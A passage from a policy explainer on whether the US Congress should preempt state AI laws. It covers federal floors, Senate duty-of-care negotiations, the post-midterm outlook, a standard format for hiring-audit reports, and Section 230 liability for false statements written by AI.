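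The text will have to define "more protective", which is difficult when each law is stricter in a different respect. For example, federal law might require a detailed incident report within 15 days, while a state requires a brief one within 24 hours. A floor also gives companies much less of the uniformity they wanted from preemption, since state rules could still differ above it.

The Senate's plans are harder to assess because the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been working with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a duty of care for the most advanced models. Their bill would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. If "state AI laws" means laws on catastrophic risk, Colorado's hiring act would survive. If it means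 every state law written for AI, the act would fall, and a federal duty to prevent biological or nuclear disasters would not help the bookkeeper.

Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will be able to block a broad suspension of state laws, but they will not be able to pass a federal hiring rule alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them.

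They also disagree with each other. Trahan accepts some preemption in exchange for federal duties, while Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House commission on AI, has denounced "any and all efforts to" preempt the states, Jung reports. Meanwhile, states are still passing their own laws. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026, although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

For hiring, Congress could remove much of the needless cost without setting a maximum. A federal minimum could require employers to calculate selection rates in one standard way and keep the results in one format that states would agree to accept. The vendor in the earlier example would then prepare one report instead of 20, and states could still require explanations or human review. Congress would have to write the states' acceptance of the format into the law, because an ordinary minimum would let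 each state keep its own.

The strongest case for a national rule on false AI statements concerns whether Section 230 protects a company from claims over words its own model composed. None of the main preemption proposals was designed to settle that question. Until Congress or the Supreme Court does, the same false summary could lead to a trial in one state and an early dismissal in another.
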